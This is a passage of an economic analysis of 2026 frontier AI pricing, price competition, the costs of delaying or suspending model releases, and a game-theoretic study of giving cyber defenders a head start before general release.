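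However, Anthropic can have earned little from skimming, because it covered a large part of its partners' usage with credits. Few of them can have bought many tokens at the $125 price in the nine weeks before it fell. The high price may have been more useful as a comparison for later prices. In June, Anthropic described the price of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as "less than half the price of Claude Mythos Preview", although it was still twice the price of Opus.

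Versioning is another way to charge buyers different amounts. A software company might sell professionals a full program and students a reduced one at a lower price, even if both cost the same to make. Fable and Mythos are also versions of one product, the same model with different safeguards, but they share a list price. Anthropic therefore earns nothing extra per token from the more capable version, and no buyer can skip the vetting by paying more.

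Offering two versions still makes commercial sense, because Fable let Anthropic reach a market that it could not reach with Mythos alone. Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards intervened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, and that a weaker model answered in those cases.

A company that versions its products for profit wants the cheaper one to stay worse, but Anthropic has tried to narrow the gap between its versions. It promised 85 percent fewer interventions on medical and biology questions with Fable 5.1, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). One founder told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions.

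The faster mode at double the price is ordinary versioning, because impatient customers pay more to get the same answers sooner. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the mode is up to 2.5 times as fast. Anthropic sells the same option for Mythos 5.2.

### What brought prices down

Competition probably did not force the June cut directly. Fable 5 scored about five points higher than any other company's best model on Artificial Analysis' index, which combines ten tests. The cut also coincided with the move from a preview for invited partners to general sale, where $125 would have deterred most customers.

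Entrepreneur's *A Price War Is Brewing Between OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was considering large price cuts and expected Anthropic to do the same. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AI costs "a huge issue" for business customers, and Uber had already spent its whole AI budget for 2026.

The cuts that followed were largest for small models. OpenAI's small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, cost $1 and $6 when it was announced on 26 June, and OpenAI cut this to $0.20 and $1.20 on 30 July (Woolf, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). Woolf points to OpenAI's own chart, on which Luna at its old price would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. In September the next version of Luna cost $0.10 and $0.50, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Introduces GPT-6 Sol And Luna*. Anthropic's small model, Haiku 5.5,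 now has the same prices for shorter prompts.

| Tier at OpenAI | Input price in June | Input price in late September | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (Luna) | $1 | $0.10 | −90% |
| Medium (Sol) | $5 | $2 | −60% |

The price of the top tier fell by only 20 percent between June and November. Open-weight models help explain the difference. Their developers publish the files, so any company with suitable computers can run them and sell access, which pushes the price towards the cost of running them. In June, Fable 5 cost roughly 50 times as much per token as DeepSeek's V4, according to Semafor's *AI price war begins*. Some customers saved up to 95 percent by using expensive models only for difficult work and open ones for the rest. Realtid's *Priskrig mellan ChatGPT och Anthropic*, a Swedish report based on the Financial Times, names DoorDash and Airbnb among the companies that had begun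 to use Chinese models.

Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that open models processed 13 percent of text traffic on Vercel, a platform for software developers, in April and more than half in August, but Anthropic still received nearly two thirds of the spending. Open models took over much of the cheap work on the platform, while customers kept paying for Claude where quality mattered more. But price competition is spreading to more expensive models. Moonshot, another Chinese company, sells its Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Opus 5.5.

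Anthropic also competed with itself when it released Opus 5 in July at half the price of Fable 5. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 scored well above Fable 5 on a test of office work and cost $17.79 per task, compared with $22.30 for Fable 5. Customers who did that kind of work had little reason to keep paying for Fable 5, even if they never considered another company's models.

*What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper models within hours of each other on 22 September. OpenAI released Sol and Luna, and Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which cost 20 percent less than Opus 5. Google added to the pressure on prices with Gemini 4 Carbon, which cost less per token than GPT-6 Astra and scored higher on Artificial Analysis' index, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026).

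Much of this competition was over programming tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, in which a model writes and tests software over many steps. Claude Code had an early lead, but Codex gained on it because it was cheaper, according to a report in The Information that Forlini cites. By early October, Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* (2026) also reported that OpenAI was gaining ground on Anthropic. These programming tools rely heavily on cached text, so Anthropic's September cut helped the customers it was most likely to lose. The company's November cut came two months after GPT-6 Astra, as its revenue growth was slowing.

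Lower serving costs probably helped too, since new chips and better software let a developer cut prices without giving up margin. But neither company publishes serving costs for individual models, so outsiders can't tell how much of each cut came from lower costs rather than lower margins. The timing suggests that competition was the main cause of the later cuts, because costs usually fall gradually, while the companies changed their prices within days or hours of each other.

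### Price per token and price per finished task

Customers care about the cost of finished work, which depends on how many tokens a model uses as well as the price per token. In April Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview used 4.9 times fewer tokens than Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of web research, and scored slightly higher. Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token, so this kind of research cost about the same with either model.

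This advantage did not hold for every task or every later model. The Decoder reports that running the full set of tests in Artificial Analysis' index cost $9,940 with Fable 5 and $4,970 with Opus 4.8, and that Fable 5 scored 5.7 percent higher. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8 both per token and per task.

Fable 5.1 cost more per task than Fable 5 despite its price cut. Artificial Analysis measured $3.76 per task at the highest effort setting, compared with $3.14 for Fable 5. Cheaper cache reads saved about $1.40, but the new model wrote about 1.7 times as many output tokens. To get better results for less money, customers had to lower the effort setting, which controls how long a model works on an answer. One setting lower, Fable 5.1 cost $2.72 per task and still scored higher than Fable 5 had at its maximum.

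The gap between the two measures was widest in November, when Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had identical input and output prices. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims that Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at 5 percent of the cost. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that OpenAI ran Fable at its maximum setting and Astra one step below its own. Fable's score also left out nine of the 122 tasks. Fable 5.1 used 11 times as many output tokens at its maximum setting as at its lowest, so the choice of setting can account for much of a cost difference like this.

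Independent figures support a smaller version of OpenAI's claim. Mynavi News reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cost $4.00 per task on Artificial Analysis' index, down 36 percent from $6.24 for its predecessor. The list price for input and output fell 20 percent. GPT-6.2 Sol matched the older Astra's quality for $1.01 per task. Fable 5.2 still had the highest score, at 65 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 62.

Failed attempts and human checking add to the cost. If *b* is the model's bill for one attempt, *h* the cost of checking the result and *s* the share of attempts that succeed, then

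cost per finished task = (*b* + *h*) ÷ *s*

The Decoder reports that one set of business tasks cost $3.48 per task with Fable 5 and $0.03 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Suppose that Fable succeeds in 80 percent of attempts and DeepSeek in 50 percent, and that checking each attempt takes $10 of an employee's time. A finished task then costs about $16.90 with Fable and $20.10 with DeepSeek. If software can check the result for free, the costs fall to $4.35 and $0.06. The expensive model is worth its price when mistakes take up people's time, and developers can keep their prices high for that kind of work.

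### Price as a safety filter

A high price could in principle keep a dangerous model away from people who would misuse it. Suppose finding a usable flaw in a program takes 200 million tokens, with four input tokens for each output token. That would have cost $9,000 with Mythos Preview and would cost $2,880 with Mythos 5.2. A bored teenager probably won't spend $9,000. A high price also deters abuse that earns little per token, such as spam, although cheap models can write spam just as well.

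Criminals compare the bill with what they expect to gain. An attack pays if

probability of success × gain > cost of tokens + other costs

An attacker with a 5 percent chance of extorting $1 million has an expected gain of $50,000, more than five times the April bill. To make this attack unprofitable through the token price alone, Anthropic would have had to charge an average of more than $250 per million tokens instead of $45. Even that might not be enough, since an attacker may be able to use one flaw in a widely used program against many victims. Attackers may also hide who they are. Thompson recounts that Anthropic has accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities.

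Defenders are in a worse position than attackers, who can stop after finding one flaw. A defender has to search the whole program and search it again when the code changes. A volunteer who maintains open-source software may be unable to afford even $2,880, and raising the price would exclude that volunteer long before it stopped a well-funded criminal.

Anthropic does not seem to have relied on price in this way. In its June announcement, it presented classifiers, data retention and vetting as protections against misuse, and cut the price at the same time. Anthropic also charged the same for Mythos 5, which lacks the cyber safeguards, as for Fable 5. Credits for vetted defenders can offset the harm a high price does them, but then the vetting keeps attackers out, whatever the price.

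## What a delay costs the developer

The cost of a week's delay depends on what ends the period in which a model earns revenue, and on how much the new model adds to what customers already spend on older ones.

### The revenue window

In June 2026, the US government was holding back new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, objected that such delays threaten the developers' finances. He wrote that developers recoup a significant part of a model's training cost in the few months after its release, before rivals catch up and margins shrink, so "every week of delay is eating into the narrow window" in which they can cover their costs (quoted in Willison, 2026).

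Anthropic's accounts make the first part of this plausible. The company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, including $2.4 billion on serving paying customers, according to *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test* (Grandhi, 2026). That leaves about $6.5 billion for training, research and internal use. Revenue after serving costs was about $13.9 billion, so roughly three months of that revenue covered six months of this computing. The same revenue also has to cover salaries, resellers' fees and other expenses, and the next model may cost more to train than the last.

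The length of the window is harder to establish. Models less than six months old brought in over 80 percent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, but that includes revenue from customers who moved from one Claude model to the next, so the figure doesn't show how long a model earns well before it loses out to rivals. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 only 12 weeks after Fable 5, and Opus 5 followed Opus 4.8 within the same summer. In such cases Anthropic's own releases end the window, whatever its rivals do.

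But rivals catch up quickly. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* notes that no paid model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has stayed on top for long. It also cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models are only about four months behind closed ones on average. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra 86 days after Fable 5 came out, at the same list price. Three to six months seems a reasonable guess for how long a top model stays ahead in 2026.

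### A four-week delay, worked through

The calculation starts from Anthropic's revenue. Press reports first put third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, and the amended filing put it at $16.956 billion, according to Rijo. The first-quarter figures in the table are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | Operating result |
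|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | More than 100% | −$1.67 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 144% | +$0.97 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 47% | −$0.57 billion |

Third-quarter revenue works out at about $1.3 billion a week. Suppose that a new model would raise this by 10 percent for 26 weeks. Both numbers are invented for illustration. The model would then add $130 million a week, or $3.4 billion over the whole window. The cost of a delay is

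revenue forgone = weekly revenue × share added by the new model × weeks of delay

so four weeks cost about $0.52 billion, or 15 percent of what the model would have added. After serving costs of 15 cents per dollar, the lost margin is about $0.44 billion.

This holds only if the window closes on a fixed date, for example because a rival's model will be ready then. If the window moves with the release, the developer still gets its 26 weeks, but they start four weeks later. At an interest rate of 10 percent a year, waiting four weeks for $3.4 billion costs about $25 million.

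| What happens to the window | Loss from a four-week delay | Share of the $3.4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| It closes on a fixed date, and the model adds the same amount each week | $0.52 billion | 15% |
| It closes on a fixed date, and the weekly amount falls steadily to zero | $0.96 billion | 28% |
| It closes two weeks later than planned | $0.27 billion | 8% |
| It closes four weeks later than planned | $0.025 billion | Under 1% |

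The second row is closest to Ball's description. If competition reduces the extra revenue each week, a delay removes the first and most valuable weeks.

A rival that is already training its next model will probably finish at about the same time whether or not Fable comes out four weeks late, which points to the losses in the first two rows. Other events would be delayed along with the release. For example, rivals can't begin distillation until they have access to the model, and the developer's own next model may slip if the same staff and chips have to finish the delayed one first. If one developer delays one model, the loss therefore probably lies between the first and third rows. If every developer had to wait four weeks, the loss would be closer to the last row.

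A shorter window raises the percentage lost to a delay but doesn't change the weekly loss. A four-week delay takes up a third of a fixed 12-week window, but it still costs the developer $0.52 billion if the model adds the same sum each week.

### Why only added revenue counts

While customers wait for a new model, they keep using and paying for the old one. Multiplying all the weekly revenue from recent models by the length of the delay would therefore overstate the loss. At 80 percent of sales, these models bring in about $1.04 billion a week, so a four-week delay would appear to cost $4.2 billion, eight times the figure above.

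The 10 percent in the example is a guess, because nobody can observe what customers would have spent without the new model. Anthropic says each new version of Claude has raised its sales, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Its revenue grew by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, an increase equal to 32 percent of third-quarter revenue. If new models caused all of that growth, a four-week delay would cost about $1.7 billion. That estimate is too high, because part of the growth came from customers who were expanding their use of Claude anyway.

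Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September. The company's run rate then rose 14 percent, from $71 billion at the end of September to $81 billion at the end of October, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026). The September figure was only about 5 percent above the third quarter's average pace, so growth seems to have been slow late in the quarter and to have picked up after the release. This is consistent with the release raising the run rate by about 10 percent, but customers returning to work after the summer could also explain it. Opus 5.5 was cheaper than its predecessor, which may have encouraged use.

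New models can also reduce revenue. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, quotes the amended filing on a decrease of about $600 million "from price reductions introduced as part of new model versions and contractual discounts". That is about $46 million a week. Delaying a cheaper model also delays the price cut, so the developer keeps some of this revenue for longer, unless its customers leave for a cheaper rival.

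Such departures are the main reason the loss could be larger than in the example. A customer that moves to a competitor during the delay may stay there after the new model arrives, and the developer then loses revenue after the window ends. The low switching costs described earlier make it easier for customers to leave, but also for the developer to win them back.

### Computing bills that fall due anyway

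Rijo reports that by early November Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, almost all for computing and infrastructure. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026) gives a total of $900.9 billion for a slightly later date.

Anthropic could avoid part of this. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) point out in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* that the company can cancel a deal with SpaceX from 2027 at 90 days' notice, but its $110 billion agreement with Amazon runs until 2036. Grandhi puts the fixed or minimum computing commitments at nearly $266 billion, plus about $321 billion in signed leases that have not yet begun. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in the newsletter thezvi, Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft "regardless of actual usage".

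About $69.8 billion of the total falls due within twelve months of the end of September, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). That averages $1.34 billion a week, slightly more than Anthropic's average weekly revenue in the third quarter. By October, sales had grown to a run rate of about $1.56 billion a week. Anthropic also had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments.

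These commitments don't add to the cost of a delay, because Anthropic owes the same amount whether it releases a model in June or in July. They would matter if a delay left chips idle, but in the third quarter the company had too few chips and spent $5.0 billion on computing rented at short notice. Holding back a popular model in such a quarter might save some of that rent. A delay also leaves more computing for customers of older models and for research.

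Because the bills are fixed, lost sales reduce profit almost in full. The $0.44 billion of margin lost in the four-week example equals 45 percent of Anthropic's operating profit in the second quarter, its only profitable quarter so far, and about 0.3 percent of its cash and short-term investments. Anthropic could easily afford a delay of this size, but its investors would notice it in the results.

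The spending commitments make longer or repeated delays riskier. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) calculates that Anthropic's annual revenue has to grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending. In a filing, Anthropic warns that slower growth could strain its liquidity and raise the risk of default, NDTV Profit reports. A four-week delay would hardly change that outlook, but a series of delays could if it sent large customers to competitors.

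### When another week is worth waiting for

The margin lost in a week is one side of the release decision. The other side is the harm that the extra week would prevent. Let *H* be the expected harm, to everyone and in dollars, that one more week of waiting avoids. Let *s* be the share of that harm which the developer itself would bear, and *m* the margin that it loses in the week. A developer that considers only its own finances waits if

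*s* × *H* > *m*

*H* includes only the harm that the week's delay prevents, for instance because engineers improve a safeguard or defenders fix flaws before attackers can find them. It is smaller than the total danger of the model because some harm would happen on any release date.

In the four-week example, *m* is about $111 million a week. Suppose the first week of waiting avoids $800 million of expected harm and each further week avoids half as much as the week before, because the most useful precautions come first.

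| Week of waiting | Harm avoided | Part borne by the developer if *s* is 25% | Margin lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $800 million | $200 million | $111 million |
| 2 | $400 million | $100 million | $111 million |
| 3 | $200 million | $50 million | $111 million |
| 4 | $100 million | $25 million | $111 million |

A developer that bore all the harm would wait three weeks, because a fourth week would cost more in lost margin than it would save in avoided harm. A developer that bears a quarter of the harm waits only one week, even though it knows exactly how dangerous the model is and calculates correctly. Waiting the other two weeks would have avoided $600 million of harm at a cost of about $222 million in margin, so the early release leaves society about $378 million worse off.

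In this example, each halving of *s* brings the release forward by about a week, which is how long *H* takes to halve. When *s* is 10 percent, the developer doesn't wait at all. Better risk assessment can't close this gap, because the developer already knows *H*. To wait longer, it would have to bear more of the harm, follow a rule that overrides the calculation, or care about the harm for its own sake.

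The example has so far ignored what customers lose by waiting. If a week's delay costs them as much as it costs the developer, society loses $222 million a week, and the best delay for society is only two weeks. A developer that bears 25 percent of the harm still releases a week too early. In general, when customers lose as much as the developer does, the developer releases too early if it bears less than half of the harm and too late if it bears more. Society loses less than this if some of the developer's lost margin goes to its rivals.

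Nobody has measured *s* for a frontier developer. Lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation would make the developer pay for part of the damage from a dangerous release. A minor incident might cost the developer more than it cost the victims, if it led to strict new rules. But the share has to fall as the damage grows. Hürriyet Daily News puts Anthropic's value at $1 trillion. A company worth that much could bear at most a tenth of a $10 trillion catastrophe, even if a court held it liable for everything. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. The financial reason to wait is therefore weakest, relative to the harm, for the worst disasters.

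### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government stopped sales of Anthropic's two best models three days after their launch. The halt is the closest thing to an experiment on what losing weeks of sales costs a developer, because the timing did not depend on Anthropic's view of demand or on whether its safeguards were ready.

The order arrived at 17:21 Washington time on Friday 12 June, according to San Marino RTV's *Pressioni governo Usa su Anthropic*. It cited national security and used export-control rules to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether they were inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not filter users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its other models available. Customers billed in the United States accounted for 72 percent of first-half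 revenue, as Grandhi reports, so the company probably cut off many people the order did not cover.

Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after a suspension of about 19 days. No figures for lost customers or revenue appear to be public. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes the suspension and warns that similar measures could cause "significant reputational harm". The prospectus also mentions possible "material revenue losses", but in connection with events in February, when the president told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and the Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk.

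Adapting the four-week example gives a rough estimate of the loss. Second-quarter revenue averaged $0.89 billion a week. If the new models would have added 10 percent to that, 19 days without them cost about $240 million, or 2 percent of the quarter's revenue. The loss may well be lower, since few customers could have moved much of their work to a model within three days of its launch. Subscribers were also due to use Fable 5 free until 22 June, so Anthropic lost few subscriber sales in about the first ten days.

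A loss of that size can't be detected in the published accounts. All but the last few hours of the suspension fell in the second quarter, when revenue rose by $6.8 billion and Anthropic made its first operating profit. The quarter might have been slightly better without the suspension.

Growth slowed sharply in the third quarter, after the models were back on sale. Customers who left in June and stayed away could have contributed to that, but there are many other possible causes:

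- Anthropic cut off customers who had broken its usage rules in August. It estimates that they had brought in 5 to 7 percent of revenue between January and September, as Grandhi reports. At third-quarter sales, that is $65 million to $91 million a week.
- The price reductions and discounts that Nolan reports took about $600 million off quarterly revenue.
- Thezvi points to dissatisfaction with several Opus models, concern about the data retention required for Fable, and competition from GPT-6 Astra. The newsletter also mentions claims that usage is seasonally weak in the third quarter.

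Understanding AI calls the reason for the slowdown the biggest open question about Anthropic's finances. Outsiders can't separate the effect of a 19-day suspension from other causes without a record of which customers left, when and why.

The suspension also differs from an ordinary delay because customers already had the model and could come to depend on it. Withdrawing it suddenly can therefore damage trust in a way that launching it late doesn't. In ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026), Jan Karstens of the software company Avantra recalls that teams which had planned for the loss of a model "barely noticed", while everyone else had to scramble. But customers could fall back on Opus 4.8, as they would have if Fable 5 had come out three weeks later. In a survey of 500 US executives that ITPro cites, 47 percent said their company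 would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier shut off its service. Anthropic's withdrawal was much less disruptive than that, since it removed two models and left the rest of the service running.

### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

Later in June OpenAI also restricted a release at the government's request. The online essay *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* quotes a Verge article, based on a report by The Information, which said Sam Altman had told his staff that OpenAI would first offer GPT-5.6 to a small group of business customers. The Trump administration would reportedly approve them case by case. OpenAI announced the models on 26 June. One suggested reason for Anthropic's decision in July to keep Fable 5 in its more expensive subscriptions was competition from GPT-5.6. This implies that ordinary subscribers could use OpenAI's model by then, in which case the restriction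 lasted only weeks.

A preview of this kind costs less than a complete stop, because the approved customers can already pay. The saving depends on which customers are approved. Anthropic's five largest customers account for about a quarter of its revenue. If it had served them during the four-week delay in the example, and they had adopted the new model in proportion to their spending, the loss would have fallen from $0.52 billion to $0.39 billion. OpenAI would probably have kept a smaller share of its revenue from the new model, since it earns much of its revenue from individual ChatGPT subscribers.

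Ball objected to the government's restrictions partly because of this lack of breadth. He argued that companies finance data centres costing $100 billion because they expect to sell to customers around the world, and that nobody would build them to serve the hundred or so companies that the US government might approve. A few weeks of restricted access do little to change that expectation. But if investors came to believe that every new model would start with restricted access, for an unknown period and at the government's discretion, they might fund fewer data centres, and the cost would go well beyond the sales lost on one model.

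OpenAI doesn't publish quarterly accounts like those in Anthropic's filing, so the effect of the preview on its revenue is even harder to estimate. In the last days of June, both companies' newest models were off the general market, so impatient customers could not switch to the other company's best model, which would have protected both companies' sales. After 1 July Anthropic could sell Fable 5 again, and at the end of July OpenAI cut the price of its smallest GPT-5.6 model by 80 percent. Even detailed sales figures for July would therefore mix the after-effects of the preview with the effects of Fable 5's return and the price cut.

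## What a head start for defenders is worth

Delaying a general release makes software safer only if defenders use the time to fix flaws. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes the programme as a way to give defenders "a head start". They need one because they have more to do than attackers. A defender must find a flaw, write and test a patch, release it and wait for users to install it, while an attacker only has to find the flaw and build one working exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. If a new model speeds up both sides equally, the attacker may still finish first.

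### Disclosure deadlines as a precedent

Someone who finds a flaw in another company's software usually reports it privately and publishes the details later. Anthropic describes the industry convention as publishing 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one is released sooner. Under its own policy, Anthropic may shorten the wait after a patch if the details would help defenders stop ongoing attacks, and lengthen it if the patch is unusually hard to install.

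A 2008 economic analysis by Arora, Telang and Xu found that the best deadline for publishing a software flaw lies between immediate publication and permanent secrecy. The software's maker needs time to write a patch, but may never write one without a deadline. Landolt and colleagues apply this reasoning to the release of AI models.

Such a deadline protects users only if attackers don't already know the flaw, take longer to find it than the maker takes to patch it, and need time to turn a released patch into an exploit. Landolt and colleagues argue that AI weakens all three conditions, because attackers can now find flaws cheaply and can learn from a new patch within hours instead of days or weeks. If so, keeping a flaw secret gives defenders less time, so having better tools than the attackers matters more.

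The comparison is limited because a deadline pushes one company to fix one known flaw, while a preview covers every flaw the model could find and doesn't require anyone to fix them. Landolt and colleagues also cite Eric Rescorla, who in 2005 found no clear statistical evidence that finding and disclosing flaws makes software much better. If that still holds, defenders could use a long head start to find flaws and gain little.

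### The game in *The Oracle's Gambit*

Landolt and colleagues describe the release decision as a game with three players. The developer moves first and commits to a release date. A defender and an attacker then compete over a small number of flaws for up to 48 rounds of one week each. Their part of the game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever the attacker gains, the defender loses. The main quantities are:

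- *W*, the length of the head start in rounds. At *W* = 0 everyone gets the new model at once (a public release). If *W* is larger, the defender gets it immediately and the attacker gets it *W* rounds later (a pre-release). In a third option, the embargo, neither side gets it.
- *κ* (kappa), the chance that a player completes one step of its work in a round. Each step has its own value, and a newer AI model raises it.
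- *d*, the damage per round from a flaw that the attacker can exploit while no user has the patch.
- *ρ* (rho), the share of users who install a patch in each round after its release.
- *a*, the defender's cost for each action, mainly computing.
- *m*, the developer's cost of withholding the model for one more round.

Once the attacker has an exploit, the damage in each round is

damage = *d* × (1 − share of users with the patch)

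At the calibrated *ρ* of 0.11, that share reaches 100 percent nine weeks after the patch comes out. The defender's welfare, *u*, is negative because the game contains only losses:

*u* = −(expected total damage) − *a* × (expected number of defender actions)

The developer's payoff is

*U* = *u* − *m* × *ℓ*

where *ℓ* is the number of rounds in which the attacker lacks the new model. It is 0 for a public release, *W* for a pre-release and the full length of the game for an embargo. For each possible *W*, Landolt and colleagues work backwards from the last round to find the best play for both sides. The developer then chooses the *W* with the highest payoff.

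### A two-week example

A smaller version with invented numbers is simple enough to work by hand. It covers one software flaw over two rounds, and the flaw does $1 billion of damage each week the attacker can exploit it. With the old model, the attacker has a 20 percent chance per week of building an exploit, and the defender has a 30 percent chance of fixing the flaw. The new model raises both chances by 30 percentage points. An exploit works in the week the attacker builds it, but a fix protects users only from the following week, a lag that represents the defender's extra steps. Withholding the new model costs the developer $111 million a week in lost margin, as in the earlier four-week example. The defender's actions cost nothing.

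With a head start of one week, the attacker still has the old model in week 1, so the expected damage that week is 20 percent of $1 billion, or $200 million. The chance that the attacker has an exploit by week 2 is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 60 percent, and the chance that the defender did not fix the flaw in week 1 is 40 percent. The chance of damage in week 2 is therefore 0.6 × 0.4 = 24 percent, which adds $240 million to the expected damage.

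| Release policy | Damage, week 1 | Damage, week 2 | Cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | $500 million | $300 million | $0 | $800 million |
| One-week head start | $200 million | $240 million | $111 million | $551 million |
| Two-week head start | $200 million | $144 million | $222 million | $566 million |
| Embargo | $200 million | $252 million | $222 million | $674 million |

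A public release raises the expected damage from $452 million under an embargo to $800 million, even though it improves both sides' chances by the same amount. The example exaggerates this effect, because two weeks give the defender little time to benefit from better tools. The two-week head start is always better than an embargo, because it keeps the model from the attacker for just as long and also gives it to the defender.

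The best window depends on the cost of delay. The first week of waiting prevents $360 million of damage and the second prevents another $96 million. The developer should wait two weeks if a week costs less than $96 million, one week if it costs between $96 million and $360 million, and not at all if it costs more. Landolt and colleagues found that the best window also shrinks in steps in the full game as delay becomes more expensive, and that it is longer when the new model is a bigger improvement on the old one.

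These thresholds assume that the developer weighs damage to other people equally with its own losses. As in the earlier calculation of when to wait, a developer that bears only part of the damage releases sooner. Here it has to bear about 31 percent of the damage for even a one-week head start to be in its interest. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that a developer's private costs can lead it to choose a shorter window than would be best for society, and they leave the remedy to later work.

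### The calibration

Nobody can directly observe how likely a model is to complete each step in a week, so Landolt and colleagues used a version of the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts estimates unknown quantities from shared evidence. Their five experts were personas, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer, all run on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The evidence included published tests of attack and defence skills. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the panel's averages. A step with probability *κ* takes 1/*κ* weeks on average, and releasing a finished patch takes one more week.

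| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw, chance per week | 22% | 31% |
| Building an exploit | 14% | 26% |
| Writing a patch | 24% | 31% |
| Testing a patch | 29% | 37% |
| Average time to a working exploit | 11.7 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Average time to a released patch | 13.2 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

When both sides have Opus 4.6, the attacker finishes the exploit about a week and a half before the defender finishes the patch. When both have Mythos Preview, the attacker's lead grows to about three weeks, because the new model improves exploit-building most. If only the defender has Mythos Preview, the patch comes out about a week and a half before the exploit, though users still need time to install it.

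The full game gave a similar result. As both sides moved together from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to Mythos Preview, attacks became more frequent but the defender's losses hardly changed. Keeping the attacker at Opus 4.6's level reduced the defender's losses by 28 percent.

To test how much this depended on the panel's estimates, Landolt and colleagues used the spread of the panel's answers to draw 150 random sets of values for each step from one model to the next. They then solved the one-flaw game for each set.

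| Step between models | Draws in which a pre-release was best | Median head start | Reduction in attacks compared with a public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o4-mini | 87% | 25 weeks | 41% |
| o4-mini to Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 19 weeks | 32% |
| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 80% | 11 weeks | 14% |
| Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | 95% | 12 weeks | 23% |

A pre-release was the developer's best choice in 80 to 95 percent of draws. These percentages don't capture all the uncertainty, because the five personas used the same underlying model and documents, so an error they all shared would not show up as disagreement. A pre-release was also the best choice for the small step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, so the result doesn't show that Mythos Preview in particular needed special treatment.

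Landolt and colleagues also assumed the cost of delay. They had no public data on it, so they set it at 5 percent of *d*, which is within the range where a limited head start is the best choice. At that ratio, if a week's delay costs $111 million, one exploitable flaw does about $2.2 billion of damage a week. Only a flaw in very widely used software could do that much damage, although the one or two flaws in the game represent thousands.

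The assumed speed of installation is probably too favourable to defenders. The calibration takes an industry average of 63 days to fix a flaw and assumes that every user has the patch by then. If installations are spread evenly over those nine weeks, the average user waits only four and a half weeks, half the industry average.

For Mythos Preview and two flaws, the best head start in the game was 24 weeks, which would have lasted from 7 April to 22 September. Anthropic waited nine weeks before it put Fable 5, the version with safeguards, on general sale. The game doesn't include a version with safeguards, because each side either has the new model or doesn't. Safeguards that work would preserve part of the defenders' lead after the general release, so the comparison can't show that Anthropic released too early.

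### Leaks, rivals and hidden attackers

Landolt and colleagues assume that the attacker can't get the new model before the window closes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Project Glasswing to Use AI to Fix Software Bugs With AI* quotes Jeff Williams of Contrast Security calling it "highly questionable" that Anthropic could limit malicious uses. There have also been reports of unauthorised access to Mythos Preview.

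A possible leak reduces the value of a head start but doesn't remove it. In the two-week example, suppose that the attacker gets the model at once with probability *λ* (lambda). The one-week head start is still better than a public release if

(1 − *λ*) × $360 million > $111 million

which holds as long as the chance of a leak is below 69 percent. Admitting more organisations raises that chance. If each member independently had a 1 percent chance of leaking access, the risk would be 39 percent with 50 members and 87 percent with 200. A larger group can also fix more software, so the best size depends on how much each new member adds to both.

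A rival's release can end the head start early. Once attackers can use an equally good model from another company, further delay still costs the developer money but no longer protects anyone. In April Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, estimated that defenders had "something like six months" before open-weight models caught up at finding flaws, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. That would leave just enough time for the 24-week window, unless a rival released an equally good model sooner.

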